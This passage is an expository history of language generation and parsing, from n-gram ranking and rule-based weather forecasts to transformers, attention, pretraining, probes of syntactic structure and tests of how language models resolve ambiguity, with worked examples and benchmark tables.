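This lattice contains 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 sentences, from "The dogs ate the bone" to "Dogs eat bone". It shares the common parts, as a parser's chart does. To rank the sentences, Nitrogen multiplied the probability of each word given the one before it:

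```
P(sentence) ≈ P(w₁ | start) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(end | wₙ)
```

Langkilde and Knight's *The Practical Value of N-Grams in Generation* shows how this worked on real inputs. For one meaning, the rules produced 155,764 candidate sentences, including "Betrayal of an trust of them by me is not having a feasibility." Nitrogen chose "I cannot betray their trust." It had no rules for agreement and relied on counts from the newspaper, where "I am" occurred 2,797 times, "I are" 47 times, "I is" 14 times and "an trust" never. Counts of neighbouring words can also favour "strong tea" over "powerful tea", provided tea appears often enough in the training text.

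A second meaning produced 11,664,000 candidates, and the winner was "Visitors who came in Japan admire Mount Fuji." The counts explain the wrong preposition:

| Word pair | Count |
|---|---|
| came to | 2,443 |
| came in | 1,498 |
| to Japan | 1,196 |
| in Japan | 5,413 |

"Came to" is more common than "came in", but "in Japan" is more common than "to Japan" by a larger factor. If "in" and "to" are about equally frequent overall, the formula makes "came in Japan" about 2.8 times as probable as "came to Japan" (1,498 × 5,413 divided by 2,443 × 1,196). Each pair is normal English, and the error appears only in the three words together.

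Word pairs also don't capture relations between words that are further apart. "Admire" should agree with "visitors", but the word just before it is "Japan". Neither "Japan admire" nor "Japan admires" occurred in the newspaper, so the system compared single words and chose "admire" because it was more common than "admires". Langkilde and Knight acknowledged that the result was correct only by accident.

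Counting three-word sequences would have corrected the preposition, because "came to Japan" occurred seven times and "came in Japan" never did. But it also makes the data sparser. For "An American admires Mount Fuji", all the relevant three-word counts were zero, and a program that then fell back on single-word counts would wrongly prefer "admire".

Another weakness of the statistics, which later systems would share, was that they measured how common a wording was, not whether it was true. The input about Mount Fuji did not specify when the visitors came, and Nitrogen chose the past tense because "who came" was more frequent than "who come" or "who comes". When translating from Japanese, which often does not mark whether a noun is singular or plural, guessing from frequency gave better results than always choosing the same form, but it could still produce a fluent sentence with the wrong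 number of visitors.

### SumTime's weather forecasts

A few years later, SumTime-Mousam showed that rules could produce excellent text in a narrow domain. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen built it to turn numerical weather predictions into marine forecasts for workers such as those on offshore oil rigs. Reiter, Sripada and colleagues began by studying how human forecasters put the numbers into words, as they describe in *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts*. The forecasters differed in which words they preferred for the same thing, and sometimes in what they meant by a word.

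Reiter and Sripada (2002), in *Human Variation and Lexical Choice*, argued that people in the same language community probably attach slightly different meanings to many words, so a generator cannot just look up the right word in a dictionary. The team avoided words that only a few forecasters used and chose expressions that almost everyone understood in the same way. One was "by midnight", which, according to Arria's *Choosing Words to Clearly Describe Data*, nearly everyone took to mean 00:00.

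Reiter's *NLG evaluation* describes a test of SumTime-Mousam that used five sets of weather data, with three forecasts for each. A human forecaster wrote one, SumTime-Mousam generated another, and the third combined the facts the human had selected with the program's wording. Each of 73 regular readers of marine forecasts compared two of the three versions and judged which was more readable, more accurate and more appropriate. The third version let the researchers separate the effect of the wording from that of the content.

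Reiter, Sripada and colleagues (2005) found that readers preferred the program's forecasts to the human ones, partly because of their word choice. The study measured preferences and covered only five sets of data, so it does not show that readers made better decisions with the program's forecasts. But the readers were real users, and the program's advantage came from consistency, which is easier for a program to maintain than for several forecasters working separate shifts.

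Collecting the rules was laborious. Reiter, Sripada and Robertson (2003) tried several ways of learning from experts and from collections of text, for SumTime-Mousam and for a program that wrote letters to smokers. In both projects, the main problem was the quality of the knowledge they obtained.

### Fluent text with false facts

In the 2010s, researchers began replacing the whole pipeline with a single neural network trained on data records paired with human-written texts, an approach they called end-to-end generation. This removed both the need to write rules and the explicit list of facts that the program had selected for the text.

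In 2017, Jekaterina Novikova, Ondřej Dušek and Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University organised the E2E challenge, which compared neural networks with older methods of generating text. They provided about 50,000 short descriptions of restaurants, written by paid online workers from records of features such as price and type of food. Seventeen institutions submitted 62 systems. Most were neural networks that read a record and wrote a description word by word, but some used rules or templates.

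People generally rated neural systems' texts highly for naturalness, and one of these systems, Slug, won. Slug added a check to its neural network by producing several descriptions and ranking them partly by whether they expressed every fact in the record. Simple neural systems without such a check often left facts out or got them wrong. Some hand-built systems beat neural ones on overall quality and produced longer, more varied texts.

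The training examples caused part of the problem, because the people who wrote them had sometimes left out facts or added their own. When Dušek and colleagues corrected the examples in 2019, the rate of factual errors in the generated text fell by up to 97 percent in this small domain.

Longer texts were harder to generate. In 2017 Sam Wiseman and colleagues trained neural networks to write reports of basketball games from tables of statistics. The reports were fluent, but when an automatic checker extracted facts from them, only about three quarters matched the tables, compared with nearly all for a simple template program. A network that had learned how basketball reports usually sound could produce a plausible score as easily as the true one, much as Nitrogen had produced a plausible tense. Researchers call such unsupported statements hallucinations.

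### How faithful are large language models to the data?

Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, writes that text from large language models is almost always fluent and is sometimes better than what people write. Comparing it with a human-written example therefore makes less sense than it used to, and researchers increasingly check for false statements, missing facts and wording that does not suit the context. Good average quality is also not enough for some uses. Reiter considers a medical system unacceptable if it gives good answers 99.9 percent of the time and harmful ones 0.1 percent of the time.

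*LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (Lango and Dušek, 2025) compared three ways of turning simple facts into text. A typical input was that Chopin's birthplace was Poland and his birth year 1810. The first system was BART, an older neural model trained on human-written examples. The second was Llama 3.3, a large language model from 2024, given only instructions to write the text. The third was a set of ordinary rule-based programs whose rules were written by language models.

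To build the rule-based programs, one model designed the code, another wrote it, a third wrote test cases and a fourth analysed failures. A further model checked whether each output matched its input. The models revised the code until it passed the tests or they reached a limit on attempts. The finished programs averaged 168 lines and needed no language model to run. Six specialists then checked each system's output for the same 100 inputs:

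| Problem in the text | BART | Llama 3.3 | Rules written by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported fact | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| Minor factual error, such as a misspelt name | 22% | 7% | 0% |
| Missing fact | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Awkward or ungrammatical wording | 20% | 22% | 19% |
| Repeated fact | 8% | 2% | 2% |

The language model was far more faithful than the older network, but one in twenty of its texts still contained an unsupported fact. The sample is small, and a system that made no such errors in 100 texts could still have a true error rate of up to about 3 percent. The leading models of 2026 are much stronger than Llama 3.3, so their error rates are probably lower.

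Another of Lango and Dušek's tests suggests one source of false statements. A language model acting as judge found unsupported facts in 2.7 percent of Llama's texts about real people and things, and in 1.8 percent when the names were fictional. When the researchers swapped real names to make the data false, the figure rose to 20.9 percent. Llama may have replaced some of the data with what it had learned in training. If so, the world knowledge that helps a model choose the right meaning of "pen" can also make it report data less accurately. But the judge was also Llama, and it may have marked some accurate texts as wrong because the data contradicted what it had learned. For the rules written by GPT-4.1, the figure rose only from 3.4 to 6.9 percent.

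The rule-based programs also had weaknesses. The same judge rated 98 percent of Llama's texts about real things as grammatical, but 73 percent of those from the programs, although the human specialists had found little difference on the main test. The programs worked only with the kinds of fact they were built for, and some failed when dates appeared in a new format.

### Where rule-based generators survive

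News organisations have long used templates for reports on earthquakes, elections, sport and the weather, which follow a pattern and draw on data in a fixed form. Journalists now use language models for many other tasks, but van Miltenburg and Lin think rules and templates are still the most reliable choice when a program publishes text without human review. As of 2025, they knew of no way to guarantee that a text would be both fluent and entirely factual. Rules do not guarantee truth either, since the data may be wrong or the program may leave out something important, but they do not add facts that are not in the data.

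Rules are also easier to correct. Reiter argued in 1995 that templates were harder to maintain than a grammar, but almost any explicit program is easier to change than a neural network. When Lango and Dušek highlighted a word in the output of their rule-based system, two software engineers took 9.6 seconds on average to find the line of code responsible. The engineers also corrected every omission that the specialists had found, nearly always in under five minutes.

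The rules were also faster, generating the standard test set in seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while Llama took 106 minutes on a graphics processor. If language models can write the rules, the main historical objection to such systems, that they cost too much to build, becomes much weaker.

### Do models repeat themselves?

A generator can be fluent and accurate but still write every paragraph the same way, as template systems do. Language models have no fixed templates, but training them to predict the next word may favour common patterns.

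In 2024 Chantal Shaib and colleagues looked for recurring sequences of parts of speech. For example, "a moving story about a young sailor" and "a clever film about the early railways" share the sequence determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun. Models repeated such sequences more often than the human-written texts used for comparison. This agrees with the results obtained with the English Resource Grammar for journalists and models from 2023.

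Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, studied 707 everyday English dialogues in which sixteen models had replaced one of the speakers. Eberstadt used a parser to extract the context-free rules from each reply and from the human turn before it, then counted how many they shared. Replies from the eight models trained to follow instructions shared more rules with the previous turn than the original human replies did.

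These replies also contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to match the other speaker's grammar. When Eberstadt compared replies that used equally large sets of grammatical rules, the instruction-trained models no longer reused more of the other speaker's grammar than people did. Their odds of reusing a rule were also about 40 percent lower than those of the same models without instruction training. The study covers only reuse of a conversation partner's grammar, not whether models repeat their own patterns from one text to the next. Evidence from 2023 and 2024 suggests that models did this more than people, but the models tested were much less capable than those of late 2026.

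## How transformers changed the problem

The transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It represents words as lists of numbers and revises those numbers according to the surrounding text. It learns mostly from ordinary writing, without annotated parse trees or hand-written rules. These ideas ease different difficulties, and some are older than the transformer.

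### Word vectors

If a program stores each word as a separate symbol, it learns nothing about tradescantias from a hundred sentences about ferns. A word vector represents a word as a list of numbers, usually several hundred. Manning quotes the linguist J. R. Firth on the underlying idea: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors, so what a program learns about one word also applies to words with similar vectors.

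Word2vec, the best-known method, starts with random vectors. It goes through a large text, using each word's vector to predict the words near it. After each prediction, it adjusts the vectors slightly to make the real neighbours more probable and other words less so. "Fern" and "tradescantia" both occur near "pot", "leaves" and "water", so these adjustments gradually make their vectors similar.

Here is an invented example with two numbers per word. Suppose a program has learned from sentences about ferns and invoices that the subject of "wilted" tends to have a high first number and a low second one. It multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by −2, then adds the results:

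```
fern          (0.9, 0.1)    1.8 − 0.2 =  1.6
tradescantia  (0.8, 0.2)    1.6 − 0.4 =  1.2
invoice       (0.1, 0.9)    0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6
```

The program accepts "The tradescantia wilted" even though "tradescantia" never appeared as the subject of "wilted" in its training examples. Pereira's model with 16 word classes shared evidence between words in much the same way, but a vector of several hundred numbers can record many more kinds of similarity.

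*To be Continuous, or to be Discrete, Those are Bits of Questions* (Wang and Utiyama, 2024) suggests that much of a decade's progress in language processing could be due to word vectors. But their direct effect on parsing was small. In *Grammar as a Foreign Language* (Vinyals, Kaiser and colleagues, 2014), a neural parser that started with vectors word2vec had learned from 10 billion words scored only 0.3 to 0.4 F1 points higher than when it started with random vectors.

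One weakness of these vectors is that each word has the same vector wherever it occurs. The vector for "flies" has to represent both the noun and the verb, so it cannot help a parser choose between them.

### Attention

Attention gives a word a new vector that depends on its context. The new vector is a weighted average of information from the words in the text, and the network learns how to set the weights. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer around this operation in 2017.

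The network first multiplies each word's vector by three learned tables of numbers. This produces a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* for every word. To update word *i*, it compares that word's query with the key of each word *j*:

```
score(i, j)   = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d
weight(i, j)  = exp(score(i, j)) / sum over all words m of exp(score(i, m))
new vectorᵢ   = sum over all words j of weight(i, j) × vⱼ
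```

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and *d* is the length of each list. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing with the length. The second line makes the weights positive and has them add up to 1.

Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show the effect on "flies". Let the first number be evidence for the verb and the second be evidence for the insect:

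```
time = (2, 0)     fruit = (0, 2)     flies = (1, 1)
```

To keep the arithmetic short, each word's query, key and value are all the same as its vector. In "time flies", the calculation for "flies" is:

```
score(flies, time)   = (1 × 2 + 1 × 0) / √2 ≈ 1.41
score(flies, flies)  = (1 × 1 + 1 × 1) / √2 ≈ 1.41
weights              = 0.5 and 0.5
new vector           = 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5)
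```

In "fruit flies", the scores are the same but the new vector is (0.5, 1.5). "Flies" now leans towards the verb after "time" and towards the insect after "fruit". Both vectors keep some evidence for the other reading, which is useful because later words may support it.

Words with little relevance to "flies" get less weight. If "now" has the vector (0, 0), its score is 0. In "now time flies", it then gets a weight of about 0.11, while "time" and "flies" get about 0.45 each.

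A transformer repeats this operation in many layers, each with several sets of weights, and adds the results to the old vectors instead of replacing them. Later layers can therefore build on earlier ones. In "fruit flies like a banana", for example, once the vector for "flies" has shifted towards the insect meaning, a later layer can use this to treat "like" as a verb.

The formula does not depend on word order. On its own, it would give "pen" the same new vector in both of Bar-Hillel's sentences about the pen and the inkstand. Transformers avoid this by including information about each word's position.

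The distance between words matters much less in transformers than in older systems. Nitrogen compared only neighbouring words, so it could not make a verb agree with a distant subject. Attention compares every pair of words directly, however far apart. This takes 400 comparisons per layer for 20 words and 1,600 for 40. The work grows with the square of the length, whereas a chart parser's work grows with the cube.

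### Predicting the next word

A transformer still needs suitable numbers in its tables, and a large language model gets most of them from next-word training. The model reads part of a text and gives every possible next word a probability. The training program then looks up the word that really came next and calculates an error:

```
error = −ln(probability of the real next word)
```

If the model gives "large" a probability of 0.9 after "by and", the error is about 0.1. If the probability is 0.01, the error is about 4.6. The program adjusts all the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error and repeats this for an enormous amount of text.

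Almost anything that makes text predictable can reduce the error, including much of what earlier researchers had tried to write down:

| Text so far | Likely next word | Knowledge that helps |
|---|---|---|
| She goes there often, and yesterday she | went | An irregular past tense |
| By and | large | A fixed expression |
| He asked for a cup of strong | tea | A preferred combination |
| The keys to the old cabinet | are | Agreement with a distant noun |
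| The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too | small | A fact about objects |

Nobody has to compile a list of exceptions or decide whether "by and large" is a word, a phrase or a construction. The sentence patterns in Gross's tables also affect which words are likely to follow a verb, so a model can learn them from use. Frequent irregular forms are easy to learn. Rare expressions need more text, but any text can be used without labelling because the words the model learns to predict are already in it.

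The amount of text used to train language models grew quickly. According to Manning, the first neural language model, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described in 2000, learned from 32 million words and had a vocabulary of 31,000. BERT and the first GPT model, both from 2018, belong to a generation trained on about 3.3 billion words, and some models since 2020 have learned from more than a trillion.

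But more training text was not enough by itself. In 2007, Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google built a language model from two trillion words, about 600 times as many as models of BERT's generation used. Their model counted sequences of up to five words. However many it counted, it could not apply what it had learned about one sequence to a similar one, or use words that came before the sequence.

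Next-word training also removes the need to choose a parse tree. A probabilistic grammar finds and ranks the possible trees for a sentence, whereas a language model only has to predict words. After "I saw the man with the telescope", a full stop is likely whether the speaker or the man had the telescope. The continuation "and asked to borrow it" is more likely if the man had it, since people rarely ask to borrow a telescope they already have. A model can represent both readings until the text favours one.

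Ambiguity can still cause problems for a language model. But unlike a parser, which has to settle every attachment, the model has to settle only the differences that affect its output. In translation, for example, it may need to settle who has the telescope because the other language requires different words for each reading.

BERT learned from a variant of this task, in which it predicted the roughly 15 percent of words hidden in a text from the words on both sides. Such models are less convenient for generating text but suit parsing well, because the best analysis of a word often depends on what follows it.

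### Word pieces

A model that predicts whole words needs a list of them, and no list is complete. In the 2004 test of the English Resource Grammar, about two thirds of the strings contained a word missing from the grammar's dictionary. At first, neural parsers handled such words crudely. Vinyals and colleagues used a list of 90,000 words and replaced every other word with a single symbol for "unknown", so "tradescantia" and "wugged" would probably have been the same input to their network.

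In 2016 Rico Sennrich and colleagues proposed splitting rare words into pieces. Their method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single letters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces and merges it into a new piece. It repeats this step until the list of pieces reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the whole training text is "walked talked sacked patted sagged". The most frequent pair is *e* and *d*, which occurs five times, so the first new piece is *ed*. The program can now divide the unseen word "wugged" into *w*, *u*, *g*, *g* and *ed*, and a model can use what it has learned about *ed* in other verbs.

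The next most frequent pair is *k* and *ed*, so the second new piece is *ked*, which is not an ending in English. Because the method chooses pairs by frequency, its pieces match real stems and endings only some of the time. Attention can partly make up for a bad division by combining information from the pieces.

If the list includes single letters or bytes, a program can represent any new word, though this does not supply the word's meaning. Wang and Utiyama point out that models still need a vector for each of tens of thousands of pieces, and these vectors can take up a considerable share of a model's numbers.

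### Parsing as sequence prediction

Researchers continued to measure parsers on the Penn Treebank, so its scores give a fairly continuous record of what each technique added. The first big change was to treat a tree as a text. Vinyals and colleagues wrote each tree as a row of labelled brackets, with XX in place of each word:

```
Dogs chase cats   →   (S (NP XX )NP (VP XX (NP XX )NP )VP )S
```

The network read the sentence and produced the brackets one at a time, as a translation program produces words. It had no grammar and no chart, and nothing in its design forced the brackets to match. Yet after training on the treebank, it produced unbalanced brackets for only 25 of 1,700 sentences.

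The network was recurrent, meaning that it read words in order and updated a running summary after each. When trained on the treebank's 40,000 sentences, it scored below 70 without attention and 88.3 with an early form of attention. The version without attention reached 90.5, but only after training on about seven million sentences that an older parser had analysed. Attention therefore reduced the number of examples the network needed.

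The best single network scored 92.5. It learned from about 11 million sentences, nearly all of them news sentences that two older statistical parsers had analysed identically. Most of what it learned therefore still came from those parsers, although it used none of their methods.

Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer for translation and tested it on parsing to see whether it worked for other tasks. A four-layer transformer scored 91.3 after training on the treebank alone, three points above the recurrent network with attention. Trained with about 17 million automatically parsed sentences, it scored 92.7.

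Nikita Kitaev and Dan Klein combined a transformer with a chart in 2018. Their transformer reads the whole sentence, and a small network then gives a score to every stretch of words with every possible label. The score for a tree is a simple sum:

```
score(tree) = sum over its phrases of score(start, end, label)
```

A chart parser finds the tree whose parts have the highest total score. Older probabilistic grammars also scored small parts of a tree separately, which led to errors because each rule contained so little information. In Kitaev and Klein's parser, the score for "the man with the telescope" can depend on every word in the sentence, because attention has already combined information from all of them. The parser therefore keeps the fast search and avoids most of the errors that separate scoring used to cause. It scored 93.55 F1 when trained only on the treebank.

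### The gain from pretraining

Pretraining means training a model on a large amount of ordinary text before training it on a particular task. Kitaev and Klein also tried their parser with ELMo, a pretrained recurrent language model that gives a word a different vector in each context, and the score rose to 95.13. In 2019 Kitaev, Steven Cao and Klein replaced ELMo with BERT and reached 95.59, which was almost a third less error than the parser trained only on the treebank. Fixed word vectors had added less than half a point to the earlier recurrent parser.

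The parser became a standard tool. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026), for example, used it to annotate training text for other models.

With pretraining, several older techniques stopped making much difference. In *Dynamic Head Selection for Neural Lexicalized Constituency Parsing*, Hou and Li (2025) added head words, the main idea behind lexicalised parsers, to a parser built on BERT. The parser scored 95.81 without heads and 95.77 with heads chosen by fixed rules. It reached 96.02 when it learned which word to treat as the head, so head information still helped a little.

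Even the chart is now optional. In *Don't Parse, Choose Spans!*, Yang and Tu (2023) built a parser that selects phrases one at a time and discards any phrase that crosses an earlier one. It never compares whole trees, yet it scored 96.04 with BERT and 96.48 with XLNet, another pretrained transformer. The number of possible trees, which had worried researchers since the 1960s, hardly matters if the parser's first choice for each phrase is nearly always right.

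*High-Accuracy Transition-Based Constituency Parsing* (Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports what is probably the best published score, 96.70. Bauer and Manning revived self-training, which McClosky and colleagues had used in 2006. They had two groups of five parsers analyse sentences from Wikipedia and kept the sentences on which the groups agreed. For about 69 percent of these English sentences, all ten individual parsers had also agreed, so Bauer and Manning discarded them as too easy. Training on the rest raised a single parser's score from 96.40 to 96.61, and combining five such parsers raised it to 96.70.

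Parsers that write trees as text have nearly caught up with other methods. *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* (Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid, 2026) uses BART, a transformer pretrained to restore damaged text. The parser, which scored 96.24, copies the sentence and inserts labels among the words, so it can use what BART has learned about writing English.

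| Parser | Year | Training or pretraining | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyals and colleagues, no attention | 2014 | Treebank only | below 70 |
| Vinyals and colleagues, attention | 2014 | Treebank only | 88.3 |
| Vaswani and colleagues | 2017 | Treebank only | 91.3 |
| Vaswani and colleagues | 2017 | 17 million parsed sentences | 92.7 |
| Kitaev and Klein | 2018 | Treebank only | 93.55 |
| Kitaev and Klein | 2018 | ELMo | 95.13 |
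| Kitaev, Cao and Klein | 2019 | BERT | 95.59 |
| Yang and Tu | 2023 | XLNet | 96.48 |
| Bauer and Manning, five parsers | 2025 | ELECTRA and self-training | 96.70 |

Some of the remaining 3.3 points are due to mistakes and inconsistencies in the treebank itself. Parsers score lower outside newspaper text. *Contrastive Learning on LLM Back Generation Treebank for Cross-domain Constituency Parsing* (2025) reports an average F1 of 88.52 across five other kinds of text, which was the best result on that test. The method had a language model fill in trees that were missing most of their words, which produced new training sentences with known structures.

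Asking a chatbot for a tree worked less well. In the same paper, ChatGPT and GPT-4 performed poorly on all five kinds of text and sometimes produced invalid trees. *Constituency Parsing using LLMs* (2023) found that even after extra training on trees, language models trailed parsers with specialised designs. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about models of late 2026. They do show that writing fluently and producing treebank-style trees are different skills.

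### Looking for trees inside models

A language model might represent a tree internally even if it does not have to output one. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for dependency trees in the vectors that BERT computes. Their method, a structural probe, relies on the distance between words in a tree. In the dependency tree for "Dogs chase cats", "dogs" and "cats" are each one link from "chase" and two links from each other.

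The probe applies one learned table of numbers, *B*, to all the word vectors *h*, and measures squared distances between the results:

```
distance(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²
```

Training adjusts *B* until these distances match the numbers of links in annotated trees as closely as possible. For the sentence about dogs, a perfect result could put "chase" at (0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 1). The squared distances are then 1, 1 and 2, as in the tree. For a new sentence, a program connects all the words with the shortest possible set of links and compares these links with the correct ones.

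Using vectors from a middle layer of the larger BERT model, Hewitt and Manning recovered 82.5 percent of the links, ignoring their direction. Because the probe had been trained on annotated trees, some of this accuracy might have come from the probe's training rather than from BERT. Hewitt and Manning therefore ran the same procedure on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about how words combine, and recovered 59.8 percent. Linking each word to the next recovered 48.9 percent. Most of the difference between 59.8 and 82.5 percent must come from what BERT had learned.

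*Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* (2023) describes another method, which needs no annotated trees. It changes a stretch of words, for instance by replacing or moving it, and measures how much the model's vectors for the rest of the sentence change. Linguists use similar changes to test for phrases. In "The old dog chased cats", "it" can replace "the old dog" but not "dog chased". The method assumes that changing a real phrase affects the other words' vectors less than changing a stretch that isn't a phrase. A chart parser then finds the tree whose phrases affect those vectors least. The method recovered phrases better than earlier methods that also used the model without retraining it.

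### Do models use the structure?

A probe can find information that a model never uses. A word's vector may reveal where a phrase ends because it contains so much information about the surrounding words, even if no later calculation depends on where the phrase ends. High probing accuracy alone does not show that the model uses the structure.

In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested the objection by removing information from BERT's vectors until a simple probe could no longer find it, then checking whether BERT could still predict words. Removing information about parts of speech made its predictions much worse. Removing information about where phrases began and ended had almost no effect, although probes had found it easily. So the objection was correct for at least some kinds of structure.

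Also in 2021, Mycal Tucker, Peng Qian and Roger Levy altered the structure instead of removing it. They used sentences like "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", where the missing word is "was" if only the dog is tall and "were" if the girl is too. They changed BERT's vectors for these sentences until a probe found a different tree in them, then let the rest of the model continue from the changed vectors. In some of the models, the predictions shifted towards the words that fitted the new tree, which is evidence that those models used something like the distances Hewitt and Manning had found.

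Later experiments looked for structure that ordinary next-word models use. After "I know what the frogs devoured", the sentence can end, but after "I know that the frogs devoured", it needs an object. Researchers can run a model on both, copy a small part of its internal state from the first run into the second, and see whether the prediction changes from an object to a full stop. If it does, the part they copied helps the model keep track of the missing object.

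Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Kyle Mahowald (2025) used this method to compare questions, relative clauses and several related constructions. They located the relevant part of the model's state in one construction and tested whether copying that part also worked in others. It often did, so the models had learned a shared mechanism instead of a separate one for each construction. The effect varied with how common a construction was and which words it contained, so the mechanism was not fully general.

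Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller (2024) studied how language models process temporarily ambiguous sentences. In a sentence that begins "When the dog scratched the vet", the vet may be the one scratched or the subject of a new clause, as in "When the dog scratched the vet ran." Hanna and Mueller identified internal features that influenced the models' predictions of the next word, then changed those features to confirm their effects. Most of the active features supported one reading, but some supported the other, so the models kept both readings open to some degree. Many of the important features reflected grammatical structure, while others were shortcuts unrelated to it.

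These experiments show that at least some language models build and use parts of a sentence's structure. They don't show that the models build a complete tree like the one a parser produces. The models were also small enough for researchers to examine closely, with far fewer parameters than the leading models of 2026.

### Training language models on explicit trees

If models learn only part of the structure from plain text, giving them trees might improve them. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, tested this with models of up to a billion parameters, more than three times the size used in most earlier studies. They used Kitaev and Klein's parser to add labelled brackets to the training text, and their models learned to predict the brackets along with the words:

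```
plain text            Dogs chase cats
brackets              (S Dogs (VP chase cats VP) S)
doubled closings      (S Dogs (VP chase cats VP) VP) S) S)
```

Adding brackets makes a text about 2.4 times as long, or 3.2 times if each closing bracket is doubled. A transformer performs a round of computation for every symbol, so brackets might help only because they give it more steps. To check this, Wang and colleagues trained other models on text with one or two meaningless symbols after every word piece.

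They compared twelve designs with 100 million parameters and eight with 500 million, all trained on BBC news. For the largest test, they trained five models with a billion parameters on about 100 billion word pieces of educational web text, not counting brackets and dummies. The table gives average accuracy on eleven question-answering and reasoning tasks, and scores on two grammar tests, BLiMP and SG. BLiMP checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one. SG checks whether words become more or less expected where the grammar requires it.

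| Training text | Eleven tasks | BLiMP | SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 53.20 | 79.65 | 88.01 |
| Brackets | 53.56 | 81.79 | 89.95 |
| Brackets, doubled closings | 55.88 | 80.98 | 89.00 |
| One dummy symbol | 55.17 | 80.83 | 86.54 |
| Two dummy symbols | 55.80 | 80.36 | 86.59 |

On the eleven tasks, the best model with brackets scored 2.68 points higher than the plain model, but a model with two dummy symbols improved almost as much. The small difference between the bracket and dummy-symbol models depended on one task, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without that task, the dummy-symbol model was ahead, 55.04 to 54.71. Extra computation, rather than grammar, can therefore explain most of the gain.

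Trees helped modestly on the grammar tests, where both models with brackets beat the plain model and the ones with dummies. On BLiMP, ordinary brackets raised the score by 2.14 points, compared with more than 10 points for the models with 500 million parameters. The larger models also learned from much more text, of a different kind, so the comparison does not show that size alone reduced the benefit. Wang and colleagues conclude only that explicit trees may become less competitive as models grow.

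On the eleven tasks, the models with brackets also had the help of the parser's analysis of each question and possible answer, while the other models had only the words. Anyone using a model with brackets would have to run a parser on all the training text and on new questions, and the parser's mistakes could affect the model.

Forcing a model to follow the tree worked less well than only showing it the tree. In some of the smaller models, Wang and colleagues restricted attention so that later words could use a finished phrase only through a single summary of it, not through its individual words. After extra training to summarise news articles, the strictest model with 500 million parameters scored 20.67 on a measure of overlap with human summaries. The plain-text model scored 23.11, and the one with doubled closings and unrestricted attention scored 23.59. News summaries often need particular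 names and details, which the restricted model could use only if the summary of their phrase had kept them.

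## How well language models handle ambiguity and irregularity

Understanding an ambiguous sentence, noticing that it is ambiguous, and drawing a syntax tree for each of its meanings are separate abilities. A person who reads "I saw the man with the telescope" in a story can usually work out who had the telescope, though most people overlook many ambiguities and never learn to draw trees. Language models' scores differ greatly between these abilities too, so failing at one is weak evidence of failing at the others. Test dates also matter, because only some of the tests below include models from 2026 and none includes the strongest models of late 2026.

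### Choosing the reading that fits

*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (Coppola, 2026) reports that in spring 2025, GPT-4 chose the right attachment for 19 of 20 sentences with an ambiguous prepositional phrase. The Stanford parser got 10 right, no better than guessing. Because the test had only 20 sentences, GPT-4's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 99 percent. Statistical methods had reached about 84 percent accuracy on newspaper attachments in the 1990s, so these sentences were unusually hard for a parser.

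Coppola then showed GPT-4 parses of the same 20 sentences and asked it to judge them. It was right half the time when the question was general and 95 percent of the time when Coppola pointed out the prepositional phrase. GPT-4 could evidently choose between two attachments, but it did not reliably find where a choice was needed.

In *LaViSA*, Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino (2026) ran a larger test with newer models, using pictures as context. They collected 700 ambiguous sentences and phrases, 100 for each of seven types of ambiguity, and had an image generator draw each reading. For "a horse and a bird flying", one picture shows both animals flying and another shows only the bird flying. The model receives the words and one picture, then chooses between two or three written interpretations.

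The table gives two scores for each model. The first is the percentage of pictures for which the model chose the right interpretation. The second is the percentage of sentences for which it was right about every picture, so a model cannot do well on this score by always choosing the same interpretation.

| What is ambiguous | GPT-5.2, pictures | GPT-5.2, sentences | Gemini 3.1 Pro, pictures | Gemini 3.1 Pro, sentences |
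|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment of a verb phrase | 95.0 | 90.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 |
| Attachment of a prepositional phrase | 94.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 | 88.0 |
| Reference of a pronoun | 90.0 | 81.0 | 90.0 | 80.0 |
| Scope of an adjective | 87.5 | 76.0 | 90.5 | 82.0 |
| Scope of a word such as "flying" | 82.5 | 66.0 | 84.5 | 73.0 |
| Meaning of omitted words | 71.1 | 37.0 | 83.2 | 67.0 |
| Grouping by "and" and "or" | 73.0 | 31.0 | 85.0 | 60.0 |

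Prepositional phrases, which had been hard to parse for decades, were among the easiest types of ambiguity. Two annotators matched the pictures to the written interpretations and were right for 92.5 percent of the pictures that tested prepositional phrases, so the models did about as well as the pictures allowed. The annotators were right for 93.3 percent of the pictures that tested "and" and "or", but GPT-5.2 scored 20 points lower. Those items had three interpretations instead of two, which makes them harder for a model but apparently not for the annotators.

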